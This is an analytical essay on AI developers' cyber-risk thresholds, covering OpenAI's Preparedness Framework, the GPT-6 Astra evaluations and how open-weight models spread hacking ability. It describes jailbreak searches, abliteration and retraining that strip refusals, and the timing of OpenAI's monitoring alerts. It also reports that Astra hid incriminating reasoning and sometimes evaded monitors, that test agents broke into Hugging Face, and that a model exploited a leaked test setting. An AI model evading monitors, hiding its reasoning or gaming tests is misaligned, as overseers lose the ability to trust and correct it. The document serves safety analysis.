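Google DeepMind and OpenAI both have formal cyber thresholds. One argument against Anthropic adding its own is that most cyber attacks cost money rather than lives, and the company's policy is about catastrophes. Another is that a threshold might harm defence if it led a developer to withhold a model from the people who repair software. A third is that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without any rule requiring it to.

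The argument about severity is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statements. In June, the company estimated that, for most Glasswing partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Harm on that scale seems to belong in a policy on catastrophic risk, even if it is less deadly than an epidemic.

A better objection is that defenders need the ability, but this applies only to a threshold that blocks all access. A threshold could instead require the approach Anthropic took in April, with access for vetted defenders first and for the public only after outsiders have tested the safeguards. Anthropic would not have had to handle Mythos Preview any differently. Outsiders would also have known in advance what to expect, and Anthropic would have had a public standard to meet between 2 June, when it said adequate safeguards did not exist, and 9 June, when it released Fable 5. A company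 under more commercial pressure might not take this approach voluntarily.

The threshold would be easier to define than in biology, since testers can watch a model attempt a whole attack. A developer might set it at completing "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, which both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would have reached by May 2026. That threshold would soon need replacing because it would no longer distinguish between new models, and it wouldn't measure how they perform against a defended network. AISI is now building ranges with active defenders, which would let developers set a more meaningful threshold.

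## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and GPT-6 Astra

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has a formal threshold for computer intrusion, which it introduced in its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The version it applied to GPT-6 Astra has two levels, High and Critical. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical in computer intrusion, the first time it had placed any model at that level. The framework did not yet specify which safeguards such a model would need.

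### From a scorecard to two thresholds

In the 2023 version, OpenAI used a scorecard to rate its models low, medium, high or critical in four categories: CBRN weapons, cybersecurity, persuasion and model autonomy.

OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025. According to the change log in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company dropped the low and medium levels because they had played no part in carrying out the work. It also stopped judging safeguards by repeating its capability tests with the safeguards switched on, an approach it now calls flawed. A model that refuses every question in a fixed test gets a low score, even if someone with a good jailbreak could still get the answers.

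The company now tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. It is plausible, meaning that someone can trace a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
2. It is measurable, so that tests can follow the ability closely.
3. It is severe, which for OpenAI means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
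4. It is "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused the harm on that scale, at that cost or with that little skill using the tools of 2021.
5. It is instantaneous or irremediable, so that people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to repair it.

Three categories qualified: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of "research categories", which it studies without setting thresholds. It explained that much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so nobody can study the risk fully in the open, and that a bomb-maker would still need fissile material and special equipment.

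OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It said that persuasion risks do not fit the criteria, which cover only what the company defines as severe harm, and that many of them need a response from society as a whole. It now deals with persuasion through usage rules, including limits on political campaigning, and by investigating influence operations (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

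The removal makes sense if the framework is only for sudden catastrophes, but the fifth criterion excludes gradual harm almost by definition. A model that slowly made propaganda much more effective could do great damage without the harm ever counting as instantaneous, and its makers would have no threshold for deciding when to act.

### The definitions

A model is High if it significantly strengthens existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new way with no ready precedent. The cyber definitions use the term "zero-day", which means a flaw that the software's developer does not yet know about.

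| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a threat with laboratory tools and no human help |
| Computer intrusion | Removes bottlenecks by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and use of relevant flaws | Finds zero-days and builds working exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal |
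| What OpenAI must do | Have sufficient safeguards before release, and protect the weights | Have sufficient safeguards during development too, and halt development until it has specified what they are |

OpenAI's biology definitions resemble Anthropic's, but OpenAI measures help to novices against a 2021 baseline, while Anthropic states no baseline for its non-novel threshold.

In computer intrusion, High and Critical differ mainly in how many systems the model can break into and whether it needs a person to guide it. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, a post from December 2025, describes High in simpler terms as including models that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, which is already close to Critical.

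### Who decides, and what a rival can change

OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold" for judging whether a model may have reached a capability level. If the results leave doubt, it can order slower studies, such as laboratory trials or work by outside specialists. It treats any test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users keep finding better ways to bring out its abilities.

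An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, and the chief executive or a deputy decides. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can also act without the group, which in OpenAI's words has no ability to "filibuster". A committee of the board can review decisions and the board can reverse them, but no outsider has a vote.

OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that lowering the requirements doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

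The last condition is supposed to prevent a race to the bottom, but it still allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards substantially. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 90 on an invented scale of 0 to 100, and a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards rated 40, OpenAI could drop to 41 and still be more careful than the rival. The condition about overall risk may not prevent this, because attackers who can already use the rival's model gain little from a second one.

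Still, the clause is better than none, because a developer under competitive pressure may lower its standards anyway, and OpenAI has promised to be open about it if it does. But the three conditions don't apply when the Safety Advisory Group makes an ordinary decision about whether safeguards are sufficient, even though it also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose then.

### Three precautions and a finding

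OpenAI has announced four decisions that placed a model at a level or treated it as though it might be there.

| Date | Model | Level | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology | Precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cyber | Precaution |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra | Critical in cyber | OpenAI "cannot rule out" the level |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Critical in cyber | OpenAI believes the model meets the definition |

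ChatGPT agent could browse the web and operate software on a user's behalf. OpenAI had announced in June 2025 that its models were approaching High capability in biology, and it applied stronger safeguards when it released the agent. Its reasoning was the same as Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 two months earlier.

In December 2025, OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach High for computer intrusion. GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, was the first it treated as High at release. Later models, up to Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, stayed at High.

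On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from several days of internal tests that Astra might be Critical. It published that conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), before it had finished testing and four weeks before it released the model. The first Critical model in cyber came less than seven months after the first High one.

### The evidence on Astra's hacking ability

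ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets towards taking control. Astra scored 100 per cent, even on its lowest reasoning setting. But in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one it recalled from memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concludes that Astra's exposure to old flaws during training may have inflated the score.

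OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while using much less text. During the test, it also found and used two zero-days that nobody had planted.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, ran its own evaluations. The table sets its results beside two of OpenAI's tests.

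| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attack software like that used to contain its own models | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| OpenAI: work out how programs function without their source code, four attempts each | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Irregular: find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Irregular: complete a long attack at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

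The assessments by OpenAI's own experts are the most directly relevant to the definition of Critical, which requires a model to work without human help. In most research of this kind, a specialist suggests where to look and stops the model from following dead ends. Here the experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. Otherwise, they only supervised for safety and checked the results.

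One target was a widely used browser. In 29 hours, Astra developed an exploit that broke out of the browser's sandbox, the sealed environment that keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer. The experts found that this build of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the public release, which took another 12 hours. The other target was the core of a hardened operating system. Astra took 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

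Whether this evidence meets the definition depends on terms that OpenAI has not defined precisely. The definition requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI describes complete successes against two. Irregular's results include zero-day attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges.

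I still think the designation was reasonable. OpenAI bases its decision on all the evidence, and a model that can break two heavily defended kinds of software in a couple of days of unattended work could probably break others with more time. But the wording leaves the choice to the developer, and a company that wanted to avoid the label could have cited the word "many" and Irregular's negative results, and called the same model High.

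### Biology, where Astra stayed at High

Astra's results in biology were much less dramatic. OpenAI uses four tests for the Critical level, each based on laboratory data. On three of them, a higher score is better.

| What the model must predict | Line for concern | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether altered versions of a harmless virus will assemble properly | 0.60 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
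| How changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

Astra also fell short of the threshold on the fourth test, which concerns the evolution of viruses that infect bacteria. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and says they were hard to set. It consulted 14 outside experts for the three newest tests. The experiments are deliberately less dangerous than the weapons work they stand in for, so a low score is less reassuring than it looks.

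Astra did very well on tests closer to the High threshold. It scored 48 per cent on questions about why laboratory procedures had failed, compared with an 80th-percentile score of 36 per cent among the 12 specialists OpenAI tested. It also scored 57.8 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, the highest result SecureBio had recorded. SecureBio also reported that Astra gave the first answer to get full marks on a test of evading DNA suppliers' screening, though its reviewers doubted that the answer would work reliably in practice.

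OpenAI has started preparing for a model that reaches the Critical level in biology. It held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to identify the steps where an expert attacker would need help. In the framework's third category, AI that improves AI, Astra solved 78 per cent of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's research, a score below the threshold for High.

An abandoned biology test shows how easily such scores can mislead. Models had to pick out which of five proteins would bind to a target, and they were not meant to know that only one would. Some early versions of Astra worked out that there was only one because the name of a setting in the test environment included "single_true".

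### What OpenAI required during development

A Critical model needs safeguards before anyone outside the company can use it, because someone could steal it, employees could misuse it, or it could do damage by itself during a test. At this level, OpenAI's framework treats misuse by people and unauthorised action by the model together.

On 7 August OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter controls. It encrypted the saved copies of the model, limited who could access them, and required any code that Astra wrote to run in an isolated environment. It also began requiring new versions to pass alignment tests before staff could use them, and restricted their use for a period after that.

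Monitoring changed the most. Before the summer, OpenAI did not monitor every training run and test in which a model could use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company now monitors all tool use by Astra. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to stop the work.

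A run could therefore continue for an hour after the first sign of trouble. That is short compared with the 12 hours Astra took to break the operating system, but long enough to use an exploit it has already built. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, a rough indication of what a rival could save by not monitoring.

For two weeks, OpenAI also stopped some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical.

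### The public version and the version for vetted defenders

OpenAI began releasing Astra for general use on 3 September, but limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities. The standard version helps with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that this version blocks the creation of exploits. A small group of testers got the advanced abilities first. Other defenders apply through a programme called Daybreak, whose first level of extra access is Daybreak Blue.

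Organisations can apply for access on behalf of their teams, and individuals must prove their identity and turn on extra account security. The system card shows how much this access changes the share of tasks that Astra completes.

| Task | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Building an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Authorised attacks that test a system's defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

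With Daybreak Blue access, Astra completes every task in the set for finding, analysing and patching flaws. It fully completes only 3.5 per cent of a separate set of advanced hacking requests, so defenders in the programme still don't get an unrestricted model.

The gap in the first row matters because defenders decide what to repair first by proving which flaws are exploitable. The maintainers of curl, who received four false alarms and one real flaw from Mythos Preview, would have welcomed such proof. But attackers can use a working exploit too. Standard access relies on refusals and classifiers for protection, while Daybreak Blue relies much more on identity checks and on trusted users keeping their accounts safe. Anthropic's experience with contractors and resellers shows how those safeguards can fail, and OpenAI includes stolen trusted accounts among the threats it plans for.

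Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. ChatGPT users may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but the task stops if a company is running Astra inside its own software.

OpenAI protects the standard version of Astra with several layers of defence. It trained the model to refuse forbidden requests, and in its tests Astra turned down 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests disguised with jailbreaks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or hacking, and a slower model reads those and blocks dangerous answers. Accounts that look risky get a version that refuses more requests.

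OpenAI used at least 200,000 hours of processor time on one part of its automated search for jailbreaks. The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI says it has put measures in place against them. Four outside firms also tried to jailbreak the model. They could see which layer of safeguards had blocked each attempt, but found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

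Those criteria measure how much forbidden help a jailbreak gets from the model and how much it worsens the model's answers. They overlap with the scoring questions that Anthropic proposed after its dispute with the US government over Fable 5. *Path to Astra* (2026) says that OpenAI is working with industry partners on a common rating system. If developers and governments used one scale, "no serious jailbreak found" would mean the same thing for every model.

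### A standard that came after the model

When OpenAI wrote the 2025 framework, it had no model at the Critical level and no detailed plan for one. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

The update did not come in time, so OpenAI applied the 2025 definitions to Astra in September 2026. It had worked out its response to Critical in a series of blog posts over the preceding four weeks. Work that met the new controls continued throughout August, so development did not stop completely.

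OpenAI can defend continuing some work on Astra. By the time it declared the model Critical, it had specified controls for it and paused the work that didn't comply. A complete halt would also have stopped the safety tests that showed what Astra could do. But OpenAI specified controls only for Astra and didn't publish a standard for Critical models in general. It judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm without saying beforehand what would count as sufficient, so outsiders still have no standard for judging the next Critical model.

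In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI has cited the incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons to go beyond its existing framework.

On 18 August OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework so that it covers monitoring, alignment and security throughout training as well as at release. The people who would normally do this work had just been through a reorganisation that changed who was in charge. The Financial Times reported in mid-2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for preparedness, but OpenAI disputes this.

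In May 2026, OpenAI published a document on legal compliance that kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for the company's internal decisions. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, returned to the subject of thresholds. It discussed standards for the whole industry and did not mention a new version of OpenAI's own framework.

### Limits set by perplexity

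In the November post, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, propose that society limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with limits that can rise as safety methods improve. They also propose requiring developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. They favour using perplexity, alongside other tests, to set those thresholds.

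Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage it has not seen in training and records the probability, *p*, that it gave to each actual next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(*p*) over the passage, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average. Suppose a model gives "butter" a probability of one half in one sentence and "dough" a probability of one eighth in another, and both words are correct. The log-perplexity is (0.69 + 2.08) ÷ 2, or about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

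Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for the measure on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He thinks that most of the surprising new abilities come from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and that the later stages mainly bring them out. The table combines his figures with others reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The last column is calculated from these figures, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

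| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the right token (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| New abilities in hacking and mathematics | Below 0.80 | Above 45% |
| Model that began answering long-open mathematical questions | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further surprises | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

The measure stays useful as models improve, because a model can nearly always predict text a little better. By contrast, developers keep retiring tests that new models find too easy, and ExploitBench is already too easy for Astra. The measure also reflects better training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* prefers it to computing power for that reason, but doubts that it is exactly the right measure.

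But the range in the table is narrow, so small differences in method can matter. Developers split text into tokens in different ways. Suppose that a model's values of −ln(*p*) for a passage add up to 1,000. The log-perplexity is 0.91 if the developer splits the passage into 1,100 tokens and 0.80 if it uses 1,250, although the model predicts the passage equally well. That difference is as large as the one between GPT-4 and the models that brought new hacking abilities.

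Developers could fix this by averaging over characters instead of tokens. They would also have to agree on a test passage and keep it out of everyone's training data, which is harder. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI's figures currently come from its internal code and outsiders cannot check them.

Besides the problem of comparison, Pachocki acknowledges three other problems with perplexity, which Mint's *Explained* lists. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and near it a tiny gain could mean a large rise in ability. Perplexity also misses improvements made after the first stage of training, including the step-by-step reasoning that modern models rely on.

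For misuse, that last weakness is the most serious. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. In that period, OpenAI's systems went from giving experts a statistically insignificant advantage in planning a biological threat to being treated as High in biology. A limit based on perplexity alone would have barely reflected that change. The measure looks better for hacking, since the scores began improving again with GPT-5.3, the first generation that OpenAI treated as High in cyber.

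Even there, nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki says so, and he doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. A regulator who wants to keep the chance of an epidemic below some figure can't translate that figure into a perplexity, but could at least try to translate it into the share of novices who succeed in a laboratory.

Perplexity would work better as a signal to stop and test. Anthropic's first policy used effective compute this way, with a full round of tests after each fourfold increase. A fall in perplexity by an agreed amount could also trigger tests, and a developer would notice it during training.

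The proposed limit is also unfinished. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki gave no figure for the first threshold and no date. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that OpenAI does not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Amodei, who had published his own proposals a few hours earlier, welcomed the measure but wants public agencies or licensed testers to have the power to block a model.

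OpenAI says that before developers pass the first threshold, they should have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing. Astra would have been hard to judge by this standard. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI reported these findings in the system card on the day it released the model.

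## gpt-oss and the spread of abilities through open-weight models

OpenAI can monitor how people use GPT-6 Astra because the model runs on servers it controls. It gave up that control over an earlier model, gpt-oss-120b, on 5 August 2025, when it published the weights for anyone to download. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could.

### What a developer gives up

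Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the developer's classifiers and train away its refusals, just as someone who stole the weights could. The developer doesn't see the conversations, so it can't identify and ban suspicious users. Some people remove the refusals by "abliteration", which edits the weights directly. A search for the word on the model-hosting site Hugging Face returns more than 8,000 models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

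The developer also can't correct a mistake once it has published a model's weights. When Anthropic discovered that its classifiers weren't running for its contractors, it could switch them on, but a developer that finds a danger in a published model can take down only its own copy. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" for models with dangerous abilities.

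Nearly everything therefore depends on what the developer puts into the model and whether it publishes the weights at all.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Developers of earlier open-weight models mostly reported how often the models refused harmful requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that this tests the version the developer releases, which an attacker can change. On questions about the stages of making a biological threat, the released version of gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI retrained the model, it scored higher than the experts, who got roughly 20 per cent.

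The team imagined an attacker with expertise in machine learning, specialist data and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They then took the attacker's role, using the reinforcement-learning system that OpenAI uses to train its own models.

The researchers began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell almost to zero, and it kept its general abilities. For biology, they trained it on specialist questions and on using a web browser. They also had it look for errors that another model had planted in laboratory instructions. For hacking, they trained it on 264 competition puzzles and blocked the websites that contained the solutions.

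The researchers compared the result with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High threshold. In biology, they also compared it with open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point better | About equal to the best |
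| Finding errors in laboratory instructions | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek's |
| Long answers on making a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Diagnosing failures in unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside biology tests by SecureBio, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
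| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored 0% | Not compared |

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from access to a browser. Neither helped with hacking, because the original model had never refused hacking tasks and the retrained model didn't try to browse in 74 per cent of its attempts. Its failures were usually due to general problems, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools or giving up on a promising approach.

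Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 tries at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75 per cent of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a copy of some software for flaws, but on a live network the failures would probably alert the defenders.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after this retraining, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

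### Judging a release by what it adds

There is a good argument for comparing a new open model with those already available. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding the new one denies it to legitimate users and protects hardly anyone. The comparison was also cautious, because OpenAI retrained gpt-oss but not the other models, whose worst-case abilities were probably higher than the table shows.

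This argument sets no point at which developers should stop releasing more capable models. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could push open models to High or Critical without any one of them making a clear jump. They want developers to consider absolute risk as well, and OpenAI did so by checking whether the retrained model had reached High. Open models have since advanced a long way. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. Less than a year later, an open-weight model completed "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulated attack.

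The absolute test has a weakness too, because it used o3 as a yardstick. OpenAI had rated o3 below High even though o3 beat nearly all the virologists on a written test, and OpenAI could monitor and withdraw that model. An irreversible release calls for at least as much caution as OpenAI showed with ChatGPT agent, so evidence that gpt-oss was clearly far from High would have been more reassuring than evidence that it was roughly level with o3.

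A test before release also can't measure what people will learn to do with the weights later. Two months after releasing GLM-5.2, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which it built by further training the same base model. The score on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn browser flaws into attacks, rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. By contrast, when OpenAI retrained gpt-oss in 2025, the model barely improved at hacking.

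Z.ai has far more skill and data than most attackers, and it started with a stronger model, so this doesn't mean that OpenAI's researchers were careless. They noted that their training data contained no real zero-days. But better training methods can make an assessment obsolete after the weights are already public.

### Why falling costs both spread abilities and create new ones

Other developers can eventually reproduce an ability even if nobody publishes the first model that has it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two consequences of cheaper chips and better algorithms. The access effect is that more developers can afford to train a model to a given level. The performance effect is that every developer gets more ability for the same money, so the biggest spenders can reach new abilities first.

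As a hypothetical example, suppose that training a model to a dangerous level costs $100 million and that this cost falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, a developer can reach that level for about $11 million. A developer that still spends $100 million gets a model that would have cost $900 million at the start, and may discover an ability that no model had before.

Testing at the largest developers gives the world some warning, because new dangerous abilities will usually appear there first. Smaller developers catch up later, so safeguards at the largest developers alone can only delay the spread of an ability.

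Published weights speed up the access effect because one developer pays for the training and everybody else pays only to run the model. Running it can still be expensive. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), so its weights would fill 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. No home computer can hold that in working memory, although people can rent machines that do. But models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best AI within a year, according to an August 2025 estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

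### How far behind open models are

Researchers measure the lag by finding the closed model that a new open model matches and counting the months between their releases. The table includes results from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's counterpart to AISI.

| Source | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
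| CAISI, July 2026 | General, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's figure of four months is an average since January 2026. It corresponds to 8 points on Epoch AI's index of general ability, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. But tests can also overstate the gap, according to the post, because people often run open models through outside hosts, which may serve a degraded version.

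In hacking, how far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on the length of the task. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on tests of single skills. On a longer task, attacking a practice network called "The Last Ones", it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it has few practice networks. AISI also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

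Kimi K3 got further, completing the whole attack in one of ten attempts in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). About three months earlier, AISI had reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot has since published Kimi K3's weights.

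This doesn't mean that open models were only three months behind. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. On ExploitBench it never got its own code to run on the target, which the best closed models did on about 20 of the 41 flaws. Still, an attacker needs only one success. If each attempt has a one in ten chance, ten attempts give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10), provided the failures go unnoticed.

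### From the High threshold to a cheap download

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given test score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test. It also judged that the open model DeepSeek-R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

AISI's figures show why people disagree. It compared costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair always solved.

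| Closed model | Cost per task | Open model that performed similarly | Cost per task | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | 4 |

The cost fell 45-fold in the DeepSeek comparison and 2.5-fold in the GLM one. If those rates lasted a year, the cost would fall about 9,000-fold and 15-fold, respectively. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, which reflect business strategy as well as the cost of computing. The tasks that both models always solve are also likely to be easier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did much worse on the long simulated attack, so its price is a poor guide to the cost of a full intrusion.

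Even with this uncertainty, it is possible to trace roughly how an ability spreads after a leading developer first reports it:

1. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in hacking. Claude Opus 4.6, from the same month, performed about as well on AISI's tests of single skills and cost $15.17 per task.
2. On 16 June, a little over four months later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. It performed comparably to both models on those tests, at $6.12 per task.
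3. A tenth of the original cost would be about $1.52, a quarter of what GLM-5.2 cost. If prices fall 9-fold a year, that takes another seven or eight months. If they fall 900-fold, it takes two and a half.

An ability that OpenAI thought might need its High safeguards would then be available to everyone, at a tenth of the price, between seven months and a year after it first appeared. The example doesn't prove that GLM-5.2 meets OpenAI's definition of High, because OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High only as a precaution and GLM-5.2 did not match the closed models on longer attacks. But a developer that took the same precaution with GLM-5.2 would have struggled to justify publishing it.

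The safeguards that came with these models made little difference. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 helped develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. Stronger refusals would have helped only against people who use the model through a service.

### What Meta and Chinese developers publish about thresholds

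Meta, whose Llama models did much to popularise open weights, published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. That version covers hacking and chemical and biological weapons, and sorts models by how much they would help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. Under it, Meta would stop developing a "critical" model, would not release a "high" one unless it could reduce the risk, and could release a "moderate" one.

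A model is "critical" under this framework if it would "uniquely enable" such an attack and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Because of the word "uniquely", a model might not count as critical if another model already offers the same help. Meta's "high" level covers some of these cases, since it applies to models that give significant help without making the attack possible.

Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot do not appear to have published frameworks with comparable thresholds, although Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed an international pledge in Seoul in May 2024 to set and publish them. The clearest Chinese example is the framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, published with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. Its "yellow lines" serve as early warnings and its "red lines" mark unacceptable risks, much like Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and critical levels.

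Z.ai has nonetheless changed how it releases models. In August 2026 it announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. Selected security partners got access first, in controlled environments. Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws, but it says on the model's page, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected".

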